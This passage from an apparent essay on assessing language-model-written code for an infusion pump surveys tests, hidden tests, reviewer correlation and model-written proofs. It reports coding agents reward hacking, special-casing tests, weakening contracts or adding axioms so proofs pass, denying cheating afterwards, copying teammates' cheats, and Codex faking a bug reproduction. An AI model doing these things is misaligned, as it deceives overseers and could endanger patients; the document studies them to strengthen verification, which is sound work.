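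In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that nobody can ever prove anything about a running program. He imagines a specification that is true whatever happens. Any program running on any machine satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but only with a specification that would be useless for a pump. In a post the next day, Ladkin was kinder to De Millo and colleagues, saying that their account of how mathematical proofs differ from program proofs still seemed pretty accurate after 40 years.

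Fetzer's distinction is correct, and verified hardware doesn't remove it. A manufacturer could prove that the processor's design multiplies correctly, but would still have to test whether the factory had built it properly and whether this particular chip still worked. Every engineering calculation has the same limit. An engineer who works out the load on a bridge also relies on measurements of the steel, and the calculation is still useful. For the pump, the proof can show that the routine's logic never commands more than 20 millilitres per hour, but a nurse or technician has to use a measuring cylinder to check what the motor delivers.

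## Judging tests when a language model wrote the code

Language models now write most of the code for some products. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A pump manufacturer could ask a model to write both the dose routine and its tests, then send the regulator a report showing that every test passed.

The value of a report that the tests passed depends on how likely a faulty routine would have been to fail. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure the routine is correct. If a faulty version would pass the tests one time in ten, then by Bayes' theorem a pass should raise the assessor's confidence to 98.9%. If a faulty version would pass nine times in ten, a pass should raise it only to 90.9%. Faulty code is more likely to pass if the model wrote it to fit tests it had seen, or if the code and the tests are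 based on the same misunderstanding.

### Code that fits the tests it has seen

Suppose a model's first version of the dose routine has the 16-bit overflow from the earlier examples. A tester exposes it by adding a test for a 70 kg adult on a dose of 100 at a concentration of 1,000. The right repair uses 32 bits for every product, but the model could also make the test pass by using 32 bits only for doses of 100 or more. At a dose of 99, the product would still wrap round, and the pump would deliver 0.3 millilitres per hour instead of 6.9.

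Programmers sometimes make repairs like this too, but the way developers train coding models encourages them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a programming task and automatic tests run on the result. If the tests pass, training strengthens whatever the model did, including any shortcuts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. *SpecBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, cites a study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

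Even without cheating, a model can write a patch that passes its tests but is wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real problem reports from open-source projects, counts a model's patch as a solution if it passes tests that the project's developers wrote. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined passing patches with a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between the model's patch and the developers' own. The researchers inspected 30% of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 of them wrong. From this, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong and that these had inflated the scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Running all the developers' tests would have missed half of the 22.

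The estimate comes from a small sample and older models, but a 2026 study of harder repairs found similar problems. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious security flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no wrong changes in the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place, much like the pump repair that starts at a dose of 100.

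Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer danluu gave agents the published specification of Zstd, a compression format, and judged their programs with tests the agents never saw. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed all the tests about 63% of the time at medium effort and 77% at a higher setting. Programs by GPT-6 Astra did so over 99% of the time at medium effort. On a much larger task based on the document converter Pandoc, no set of instructions led to a program that passed every test, even after about 14 rounds of work. Zstd also has a precise public specification and existing implementations that may have been in a model's training data, while a new pump's requirements are likely to be vaguer.

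### How often agents cheat

The rate of cheating varies greatly between models and tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, tested three commercial coding agents on programming problems and looked for code with the expected test results written into it. On 145 clearly stated problems, the agents did this 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of the time. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some answers that a reader could consider correct, they did it on four, three and two problems (44%, 33% and 22%). The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. A manufacturer should clarify any ambiguous requirements before asking a model to write the code.

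In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, including one for reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and reports these results:

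| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are good evidence that the choice of model matters, but they don't measure how likely a particular routine is to contain a cheat. The uncertainty is wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with tests, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file another team was using. Even a low rate adds up over a large project. If a manufacturer's agent cheated on 0.8% of 500 separate tasks, about four results would involve cheating.

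Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 records audited. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. Cybersecurity tasks may lead to more cheating than writing a dose routine would, so the reduction is more informative here than the rates themselves.

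Asking the model afterwards what it did isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating by all five models in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models, when asked afterwards about what they had done, said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI used another model to look for cheating and warns that this monitor may have missed cases, so its cheating rates are lower bounds.

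When manufacturers use teams of agents, cheating can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six models. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If one agent's special case for the pump fails review, the manufacturer should therefore delete it from the record that the other agents can read.

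There is less evidence from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, 45 of them about tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports, and a reader can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

### A unit mistake in the code and its tests

A model can also write a useless test in good faith. Suppose the requirements for the pump say that the dose routine receives the patient's weight, but only a separate document about the entry screen says that the screen sends it in tenths of a kilogram. A model takes the weight to be in whole kilograms. The rate has to be in tenths of a millilitre, so the model multiplies by ten:

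```
rate := (dose * weight * 10) div concentration
```

The model then writes a test for a 70 kg adult, with a dose of 20, a weight of 70 and a concentration of 1,000. The test expects a rate of 14, in tenths of a millilitre per hour, and it passes. A pharmacist who checks the answer with a calculator will agree, because this patient should get 1.4 millilitres per hour. But the real screen sends the weight as 700, so the routine returns 140 and the pump delivers 14.0 millilitres per hour, ten times the prescribed dose. This rate is below the cap, so the alarm stays off.

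The usual measures of test quality don't reveal the mistake, because the model's tests could reach full coverage and a perfect mutation score despite it. Asking the same model for a thousand more tests would add little, since it would probably use whole kilograms in those too.

In August 2026, danluu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* compared 26 ways of telling GPT-5.6 Sol how to test its Zstd program, including test-driven development and fuzzing. With no instructions about testing, the model wrote many worthless unit tests. Giving no instructions was still one of the best options for correctness, because asking for a particular technique mostly made the results worse. The number of tests in a supplier's report, or a claim that the model used a respected method, is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

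None of this measures how often a model that misreads a requirement repeats the mistake in its tests. The studies of SWE-bench patches and Zstd programs couldn't measure it because they used tests that the coding model hadn't written. For a pump, it is safest to assume that the coding model's own tests can't detect a requirement it misread.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A manufacturer might ask a second model to review the routine, or to write another version and compare the outputs. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

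*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. The average correlation was almost the same on the 414 questions left after removing those whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier work, so the comparison is loose. An outcome that surprised everyone would also push people's errors in the same direction.

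For a rough idea of what such correlations could mean for review, suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. For yes-or-no outcomes with correlation *r* and an individual miss rate of *p*, both miss a defect with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

At a correlation of 0.2, both reviewers would miss 2.8%. At 0.77, the average in the forecasting study, both would miss 7.9%, so the second reviewer would catch only about a fifth of what the first one missed. This is only an illustration, because forecasting errors may be a poor guide to code review.

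*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, possibly because they tend to choose wrong answers that are close to the right one. That explanation would not be reassuring for the pump, because rounding a newborn's rate down to zero is a plausible wrong answer of this kind.

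Neither study tested programs. Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with versions of one program written by many different models would show how often they fail on the same input. Until someone publishes such a result for safety-critical code, an assessor has no basis for multiplying the failure rates of versions by different models to estimate how often they fail together. A second model from another developer is still a better choice than a second copy of the first.

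### What models add to testing

Models have also made some kinds of testing much less work. In property-based testing, a person states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works out such rules from a program's code and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. Anthropic says the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and that people carefully reviewed each one before reporting it.

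For the dose routine, an agent might propose the rule that raising the dose never lowers the rate. This would expose the 16-bit overflow, because the rate for a 70 kg adult at a concentration of 1,000 falls from 65 at a dose of 93 to 0 at a dose of 94. The rule wouldn't reveal a unit mistake, and rules that an agent infers from the code may repeat the code's mistakes.

Models can write good fuzzers too. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes one for ptxas, Nvidia's tool for producing graphics-chip machine code. A model wrote the whole fuzzer, and the engineer never read its code. Within three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and a week later the total was about 80, though some probably shared a cause. Leaving a fuzzer's code unread is reasonable if somebody can confirm each failure it reports. But if a fuzzer finds nothing, somebody should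 read its code, since it may have tested nothing useful. According to danluu, GPT-5.6 Sol's fuzzing of Zstd mostly sent random inputs down the same paths, while GPT-6 Astra's was better structured and found real defects.

Models can also find defects by reading code. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, some in projects that people had fuzzed for years. One was in CGIF, a GIF library written on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. A particular sequence of operations breaks that assumption, so tests could have covered every line and branch without exposing the defect.

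The team looked for memory errors because they are easy to confirm. Tools can detect a program writing outside its memory regardless of what the program is for. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes such universal rules from those specific to one program, like "every voter can only vote once". A general tool can't detect violations of a program-specific rule until someone specifies the rule.

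Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both on past bugs and in a search for new ones. The simplest methods worked best, which is encouraging for a manufacturer who can't build an elaborate testing system. But finding some logic bugs doesn't show how many are left, and a model and a clinician may understand the "implicit rules" differently.

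Another approach is to turn a logic bug into a failure that tools can see. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore in which a model writes short checks into the source code and a fuzzer tries to violate them. The expectation that the pump either delivers some drug or sounds the alarm could become such a check:

```
if dose > 0 and weight > 0 and concentration > 0:
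    assert rate > 0 or alarm
```

About one in 12,000 random inputs to the original dose routine would break this rule, so a fuzzer would find a violation almost at once. A clinician would still have to decide whether the pump should sound an alarm, deliver a smaller unit of the drug or refuse the prescription.

### Tests that the author model never sees

The first precaution for model-written code is a set of tests that the model cannot read. *SpecBench* separates the tests that an agent can use while working from held-out tests that check whether the finished system works. Its tasks range from small file parsers to operating-system kernels. A higher score on the visible tests than on the held-out ones suggests that the agent has fitted its code to the visible tests. For the pump, a hidden test with a 150 kg patient on a dose of 50 would expose the repair that switches to 32-bit arithmetic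 only at doses of 100 or more. The rate should be 75, but the product wraps round and the routine returns 9.

Technical barriers have to enforce this separation, because *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tried to recover the answers to hard tasks, even in an environment where no answer could leak. The manufacturer should keep and run the hidden tests on a separate system. The agent should not be able to change the visible tests or the program that scores them.

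Hidden tests also lose value each time someone reports a result back to the agent. An agent can produce a hundred versions in a day. If all hundred are faulty and each has a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If the manufacturer also tells the agent which hidden tests failed, those tests are no longer hidden. A reviewer should ask how many versions the manufacturer submitted before one passed, and whether the last round used new hidden tests.

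Hidden tests are the precaution with the most evidence. Stronger tests exposed wrong patches in SWE-bench, and danluu's hidden tests clearly separated two generations of models. But Gabor and colleagues found that a model judging the code detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did. Hidden tests can miss a special case written for a visible test, and they can also fail a program that contains only an honest mistake. Both checks are worth having for a pump, because a special case may affect a patient even if no hidden test reaches it.

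### Expected answers from the requirements

Hidden tests don't help if their expected answers come from the same misreading as the code, so someone who hasn't seen the code should work out those answers from the requirements and the documents that describe the surrounding equipment. For the weight mistake, the best test starts outside the routine, with a tester typing "70 kg" on the real entry screen and checking that the pump runs at 1.4 millilitres per hour, not the 14.0 that the model's code would produce.

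For larger numbers of tests, the oracle can be a second program that is slow but simple. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) considers comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms, and argues that engineers designing a reliable system should make sure it has an oracle. matklad wrote a small fuzzer for an old version of a Rust text-search library, and it found a known defect and one other. matklad admits that knowing what to look for makes this weak evidence. If a model writes the oracle, it should be a different model from the one that wrote the routine, and a pharmacist should check some of the answers.

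The argument for independent oracles is good, but the studies above didn't compare them with oracles written by the coding model. Such a comparison would show how often a model misreads a requirement the same way in both the code and the oracle, and it would be easy to run using requirements with deliberately ambiguous units.

Mutation scores come next because they show whether the tests would detect a wrong program. A good score is more useful if the mutants resemble mistakes that language models make. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to do this for SWE-bench. The method first generates tests for code that a patch affects but existing tests don't reach. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. For the pump, one wrong patch could use 32 bits only for large doses. The new tests should still take their expected answers from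 the requirements.

### A different reviewer

A reviewer other than the author should then read the code. paddo checked a developer's logs of 51 occasions when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. This suggests that models' errors are far from fully correlated. But the logs come from one developer and include no comparison with a fresh review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

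In Anthropic's process for Claude Code, as paddo describes it, some copies of Claude look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into the product more than doubled, while the share that developers had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is a good result, but developers only undo a change after someone notices a problem, and in dosing software, an error that affects only newborns could remain for months.

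Models are less reliable at spotting cheating in a long record of an agent's work. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports on a Meta benchmark of 169 such records, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating that researchers had inserted. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, and all but one of the others scored below 53. A supplier's statement that a model reviewed the agent's logs and found nothing is therefore only modest reassurance. The finished routine is easier to review because it is a dozen lines long.

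### What people should read

People can't read everything that agents write, so they have to choose what to review. Anthropic's process for Claude Code sorts changes automatically by risk. In a pump, the dose calculation, the cap, the alarm and their tests are too important to leave to automatic approval, so an engineer should read every change to them. A deleted test or a new expected answer needs a written reason that refers to a requirement.

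Mierczuk and colleagues conclude from the failed security patches they studied that models should be used in tightly constrained environments and overseen by skilled engineers who know the code. Their results clearly show that accepting patches automatically is risky, but are weaker evidence about how many defects an engineer would catch, which depends on the engineer's time and the amount of code to read.

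People also need to reproduce results for themselves. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how danluu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a defect in a user interface. Codex named a change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. danluu tried both versions by hand and didn't get the same result, because Codex had built an artificial browser environment that faked the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, so it still saved time. For a pump, the assessor should run the final tests on equipment the agent has never had access to, with the same software that will go into the hospital's pumps.

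## Judging proofs and specifications written by language models

A manufacturer that lets a model write the dose routine can also ask it for a proof that the routine is correct. A proof checker tests every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. But the checker takes as given the theorem and the mathematical description of the code that the theorem is about, so if a model wrote those too, somebody has to judge them.

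### What a checker takes care of

Suppose a model tries to prove that the 16-bit version of the dose routine meets its contract. It has to show that the dose times the weight always fits in 16 bits, which isn't true. If the model cites a theorem that doesn't exist or skips the step, the checker will reject the file.

Repeated attempts don't weaken the protection a proof checker provides, although they do weaken hidden tests. A hundred thousand attempts to prove a false theorem will all fail, unless the checker has a defect like the ones in Lean.

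*Proof-carrying code*, an idea older than language models, is a program that arrives with a proof that it is safe to run, so the computer receiving it doesn't have to trust the sender. *Keel* (2026), which applies the idea to small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, explains that the approach works because proofs are much easier to check than to find. In the original scheme, people still had to trust the checker and the rules of its logic. In later versions, they did not have to trust either.

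A model can still get a proof accepted by changing something other than the proof. Here are four ways to do it for the 16-bit dose routine:

| What the model changes | Why the proof then succeeds | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a precondition that the product is at most 65,535 | The proof no longer covers a 70 kg adult on a dose of 100. | In the contract |
| Rewrites the contract in 16-bit arithmetic | The code and the contract wrap round in the same way. | In the contract's definitions |
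| Adds an axiom that the product never overflows | The checker accepts axioms without proof. | In the list of axioms |
| Proves the theorem about a tidier copy of the routine | The copy uses ordinary whole numbers. | In the link between the copy and the pump's code |

One defence is to stop the model from changing anything except the proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries without altering their executable code. People wrote the contracts, and automatic checks rejected any change that weakened a claim, enlarged the trusted computing base or broke another part of the library. The whole library then had to pass the verifier again with the original contracts.

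The gates were necessary because some early runs falsely reported success. The paper attributes these false reports to too much trust in the agent and poor control of what it carried over between sessions, not to a lack of skill at proving things. It also acknowledges that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they were written to check for. The results show that the method can work, but they don't come from repeated trials, so they don't show how often it works.

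*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) also treats the agent as an unreliable producer of code, and adds three weaker checks after the proof: running the program on standard inputs with published answers, connecting it to independently written software such as OpenSSH, and testing it for timing leaks. Connecting it to other software is the most useful of these for catching a misread specification, because that software's developers probably didn't misread it in the same way.

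### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest collection so far of model-written proofs about ordinary software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they used Claude to prove 239 theorems about 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. The work took a few weeks.

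They didn't ask Claude to decide what each library should do. They started from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass generated data to a library and watch for trouble. A fuzz test for the dose routine might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data):
    if data has fewer than 6 bytes: stop
    dose, weight, concentration := first three 16-bit numbers in data
    rate, alarm := dose_routine(dose, weight, concentration)
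    assert rate <= MAX_RATE
```

A fuzzer runs this program on as many inputs as time allows. The corresponding theorem requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

Claude had to prove each theorem about the compiled program, using a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and of the parts of Linux that the program uses. The kernel of Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) then checked the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, which would take a person nearly six years to read at one line a second, day and night. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions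 has about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Using existing tests is a good way to avoid a model-written specification. People had already decided what the tests should check, so Claude couldn't make its job easier by choosing a weaker property, as long as the tests were correctly converted to theorems. The conversion was automatic, so a reviewer can check the method once instead of 239 specifications.

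Trying to prove the theorems also exposed defects. If a program can crash, the theorem that it never crashes is false, and the proof attempt will get stuck at the instruction where the program crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. This is strong evidence that proof finds defects that fuzzing misses, because OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing these libraries.

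When Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem applies only to the fixed version, so a manufacturer that uses an older copy doesn't get the guarantee. Claude also couldn't prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. The figure of 239 counts only the successes, so it isn't a success rate.

### What a program that never crashes can still do

Proving that the pump never crashes would not rule out most of the dose routine's defects. The 16-bit overflow doesn't cause a crash, and the wrong rate it produces stays below the cap, so the fuzz test's assertion would hold too.

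Such a theorem could even miss the forgotten check for a zero concentration. When a program divides by zero, a RISC-V processor returns the largest number that fits instead of stopping, so the routine would cut the rate to 200 and sound the alarm. The pump would run at full speed when it should have stopped, but nothing would crash. On an Intel processor, the same division would raise an error. A 64-bit Arm processor would return 0, so the pump would stop with its alarm off. A theorem about one of these processors therefore doesn't establish what happens on the others.

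Better assertions give stronger theorems. If the fuzz test included the earlier check that the pump either delivers some drug or sounds the alarm, the theorem would be false, and trying to prove it would lead to the case of the newborn.

Anthropic and Theorem went further for a few programs. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. This is much more informative than a proof that the code doesn't crash. But RFC 1950 mainly describes a wrapper around the compressed data and leaves the compression method to another standard, so a reader should check whether the theorem covers both.

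Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on it and on CPython, the standard interpreter. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The test was worth running because the proof couldn't have revealed those differences if the formal description was wrong in the same places.

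### The processor in the proof and the processor in use

The proofs assume a program that runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, and contains its own copy of every library it needs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem as acknowledging that most people use these libraries differently, running them on x86 or Arm processors and linking them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. The proofs used musl, a simpler library.

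Before a plain C program reaches its own code, glibc on an x86 processor tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Leip compares the two libraries' functions for checking whether two pieces of text are equal. The musl version has 14 instructions, while the version that glibc selected for the test machine has 316, including 45 jumps.

A proof for RISC-V is still useful to someone with an x86 computer, because a mistake in a library's C code will often show up on both. The proof is weaker evidence about defects that come from the compiler, the C library or the processor. A pump manufacturer should ask for a proof about the program its own processor will run, especially since such a proof now takes weeks instead of years.

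Zellic, a security company, has started to close the gap with V12. Since mid-September 2026, they have built a model of x86 programs in Lean and used it to prove a security property of one complete program linked to glibc. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The proof assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, among other conditions. The work covers only single-threaded programs that contain their own copy of glibc, so it doesn't yet cover the way most people use the libraries either.

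### Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published the first proofs that connect the security of a widely used messaging protocol to the unmodified code that implements it. AlphaProof Code, which produced the 6.5 million lines of proof mentioned earlier, analysed libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The 2005 proof about Wi-Fi covered only a simplified protocol.

Chaudhuri and colleagues separated the parts of the work that need trust from the rest. An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A separate formal description covers the instructions of 64-bit Arm processors. A team of other agents then wrote proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

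The specifications and the processor description come to about 26,000 lines, so there are 250 lines of proof for every line that somebody has to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure for the proof, over three million lines. Either way, the trusted part is small enough for people to read. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks, to read all of it, and a few minutes to read the dose routine's contract.

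The theorems cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first secret key, and the method that keeps changing keys as they exchange messages. The properties covered include authentication, the secrecy of the handshake, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security means that the conversation can become secure again after a theft.

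EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) lists several limits of the verification. The researchers verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, not all of libsignal or the Signal app. They also left out key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them, but the theorems would still be true because they assume that nobody can guess the keys.

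The proofs also depend on the underlying cryptography being secure. A computational proof shows that an attacker with realistic computing power could break the protocol only by breaking one of its building blocks, such as a cipher. Nobody has proved that those building blocks are unbreakable. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, the researchers have a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can be undone only with the right key, so it can't reveal attacks that exploit weaknesses in the encryption itself.

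These assumptions are reasonable for a messaging app because cryptographers have spent years attacking the building blocks. They are also easy to state, so they are easier to review than an assumption buried in a model of the code.

To check the specifications, the researchers reintroduced two past libsignal bugs into test versions. The agents then proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs are better evidence than a proof attempt that fails or times out. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known. A larger set, with some bugs chosen by people who hadn't seen the specifications, would better show what the theorems miss.

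### How often models write the wrong specification

In both projects, people controlled what was to be proved. A manufacturer short of time might also let a model write the contract, and several studies have measured how well models do this.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from FaithformBench, a test of systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. One system received a deliberately wrong statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system's translation required *x* to be a whole number, zero or greater. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption can never hold, and the translated statement can be proved even though the original is false.

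The translation turned an error into a vacuous proof. All the specially trained systems in the study made translations like this, and those that were best at translating correct statements did so most. The finding matters for pumps because written requirements contain mistakes. If a document gives the maximum rate as 20 millilitres per minute instead of per hour, a model might correct the unit in the contract without reporting the mistake. The contract would be right, but nobody would correct the document, and the engineer who builds the alarm display might copy the wrong unit from it.

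Compiling also doesn't show that a specification is correct. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. If both figures cover the same statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

Programs show a similar gap. In *Verified but Vacuous*, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the model-written samples, but only 1.9% were tied to a predicate in the specification, which is a named property such as "this is the correct rate for this patient". Without that tie, the verifier may be checking something much less useful.

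The researchers caution against reading too much into the 1.9%, because a program can be correct without the tie and a contract can express the same property in other words. More worrying for a reviewer, they also found that 11% to 15% of the samples with such a tie still failed hidden tests. Looking for the right predicate in a contract is therefore a useful first check, but the program still needs tests with independent answers.

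Asking another model to review the specification helps, but not enough. *Verus-SpecGym*, which studied specifications for Rust programs, found that model judges missed 26% of the failures. According to Tolmach and Klaus's summary, the faulty specifications left out assumptions about the inputs, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. If 30% of a supplier's specifications are faulty, and a judge with that miss rate approves all the good ones, about 10% of the specifications it approves will still be faulty. That is much better than 30%, but too many for software that controls drug doses.

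An October 2026 study found that faulty code can mislead a model writing its specification, just as it can mislead an engineer. If a programmer typed 2,000 instead of 200 for the maximum rate, a model that reads the code may write a contract that allows rates up to 2,000. The proof will then succeed, and the wrong limit will appear to be correct. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving the model the requirements and hiding the code until somebody has approved the contract.

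### When the proof is about a different program

Even a good specification is little use if the formal model of the code is wrong. This problem arises when a language model reads source code and rewrites it in a language for proofs. It doesn't arise in the same way for the proofs about compiled programs, where the proof covers the program itself.

SysMoBench tests this with TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. Tolmach and Klaus report that its developers asked Claude for a description of etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading language models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46%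 for agreement with the real code.

A mistake of this kind can be very small. In a specification of ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates computers, a language model stored received votes as a set, which kept old votes. The real code overwrites a sender's old vote with the new one.

A similar choice could hide the repeated order that gives a patient 10 millilitres instead of 5. If a model of the pump stores orders in a set, a second copy of the same order changes nothing, because a set can't contain the same item twice. A proof that the patient gets only one dose will then succeed, even if the real software keeps orders in a list and delivers both doses.

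Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator, a program that converts source code into a mathematical model by fixed rules. Someone can prove the rules correct, as CompCert's developer did for a compiler, and fixing one faulty rule corrects the model of every program that uses it. It takes less work to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. For the dose routine, this would expose the 16-bit overflow almost immediately if the model used ordinary arithmetic. It would be much less likely to expose the failure that occurs when the nurse clears the concentration between the check and the division, because that depends on timing.

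### Will cheap proof make verification ordinary?

Before these results, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification common. Verification used to be too expensive for most software, but a model can now write the proof. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

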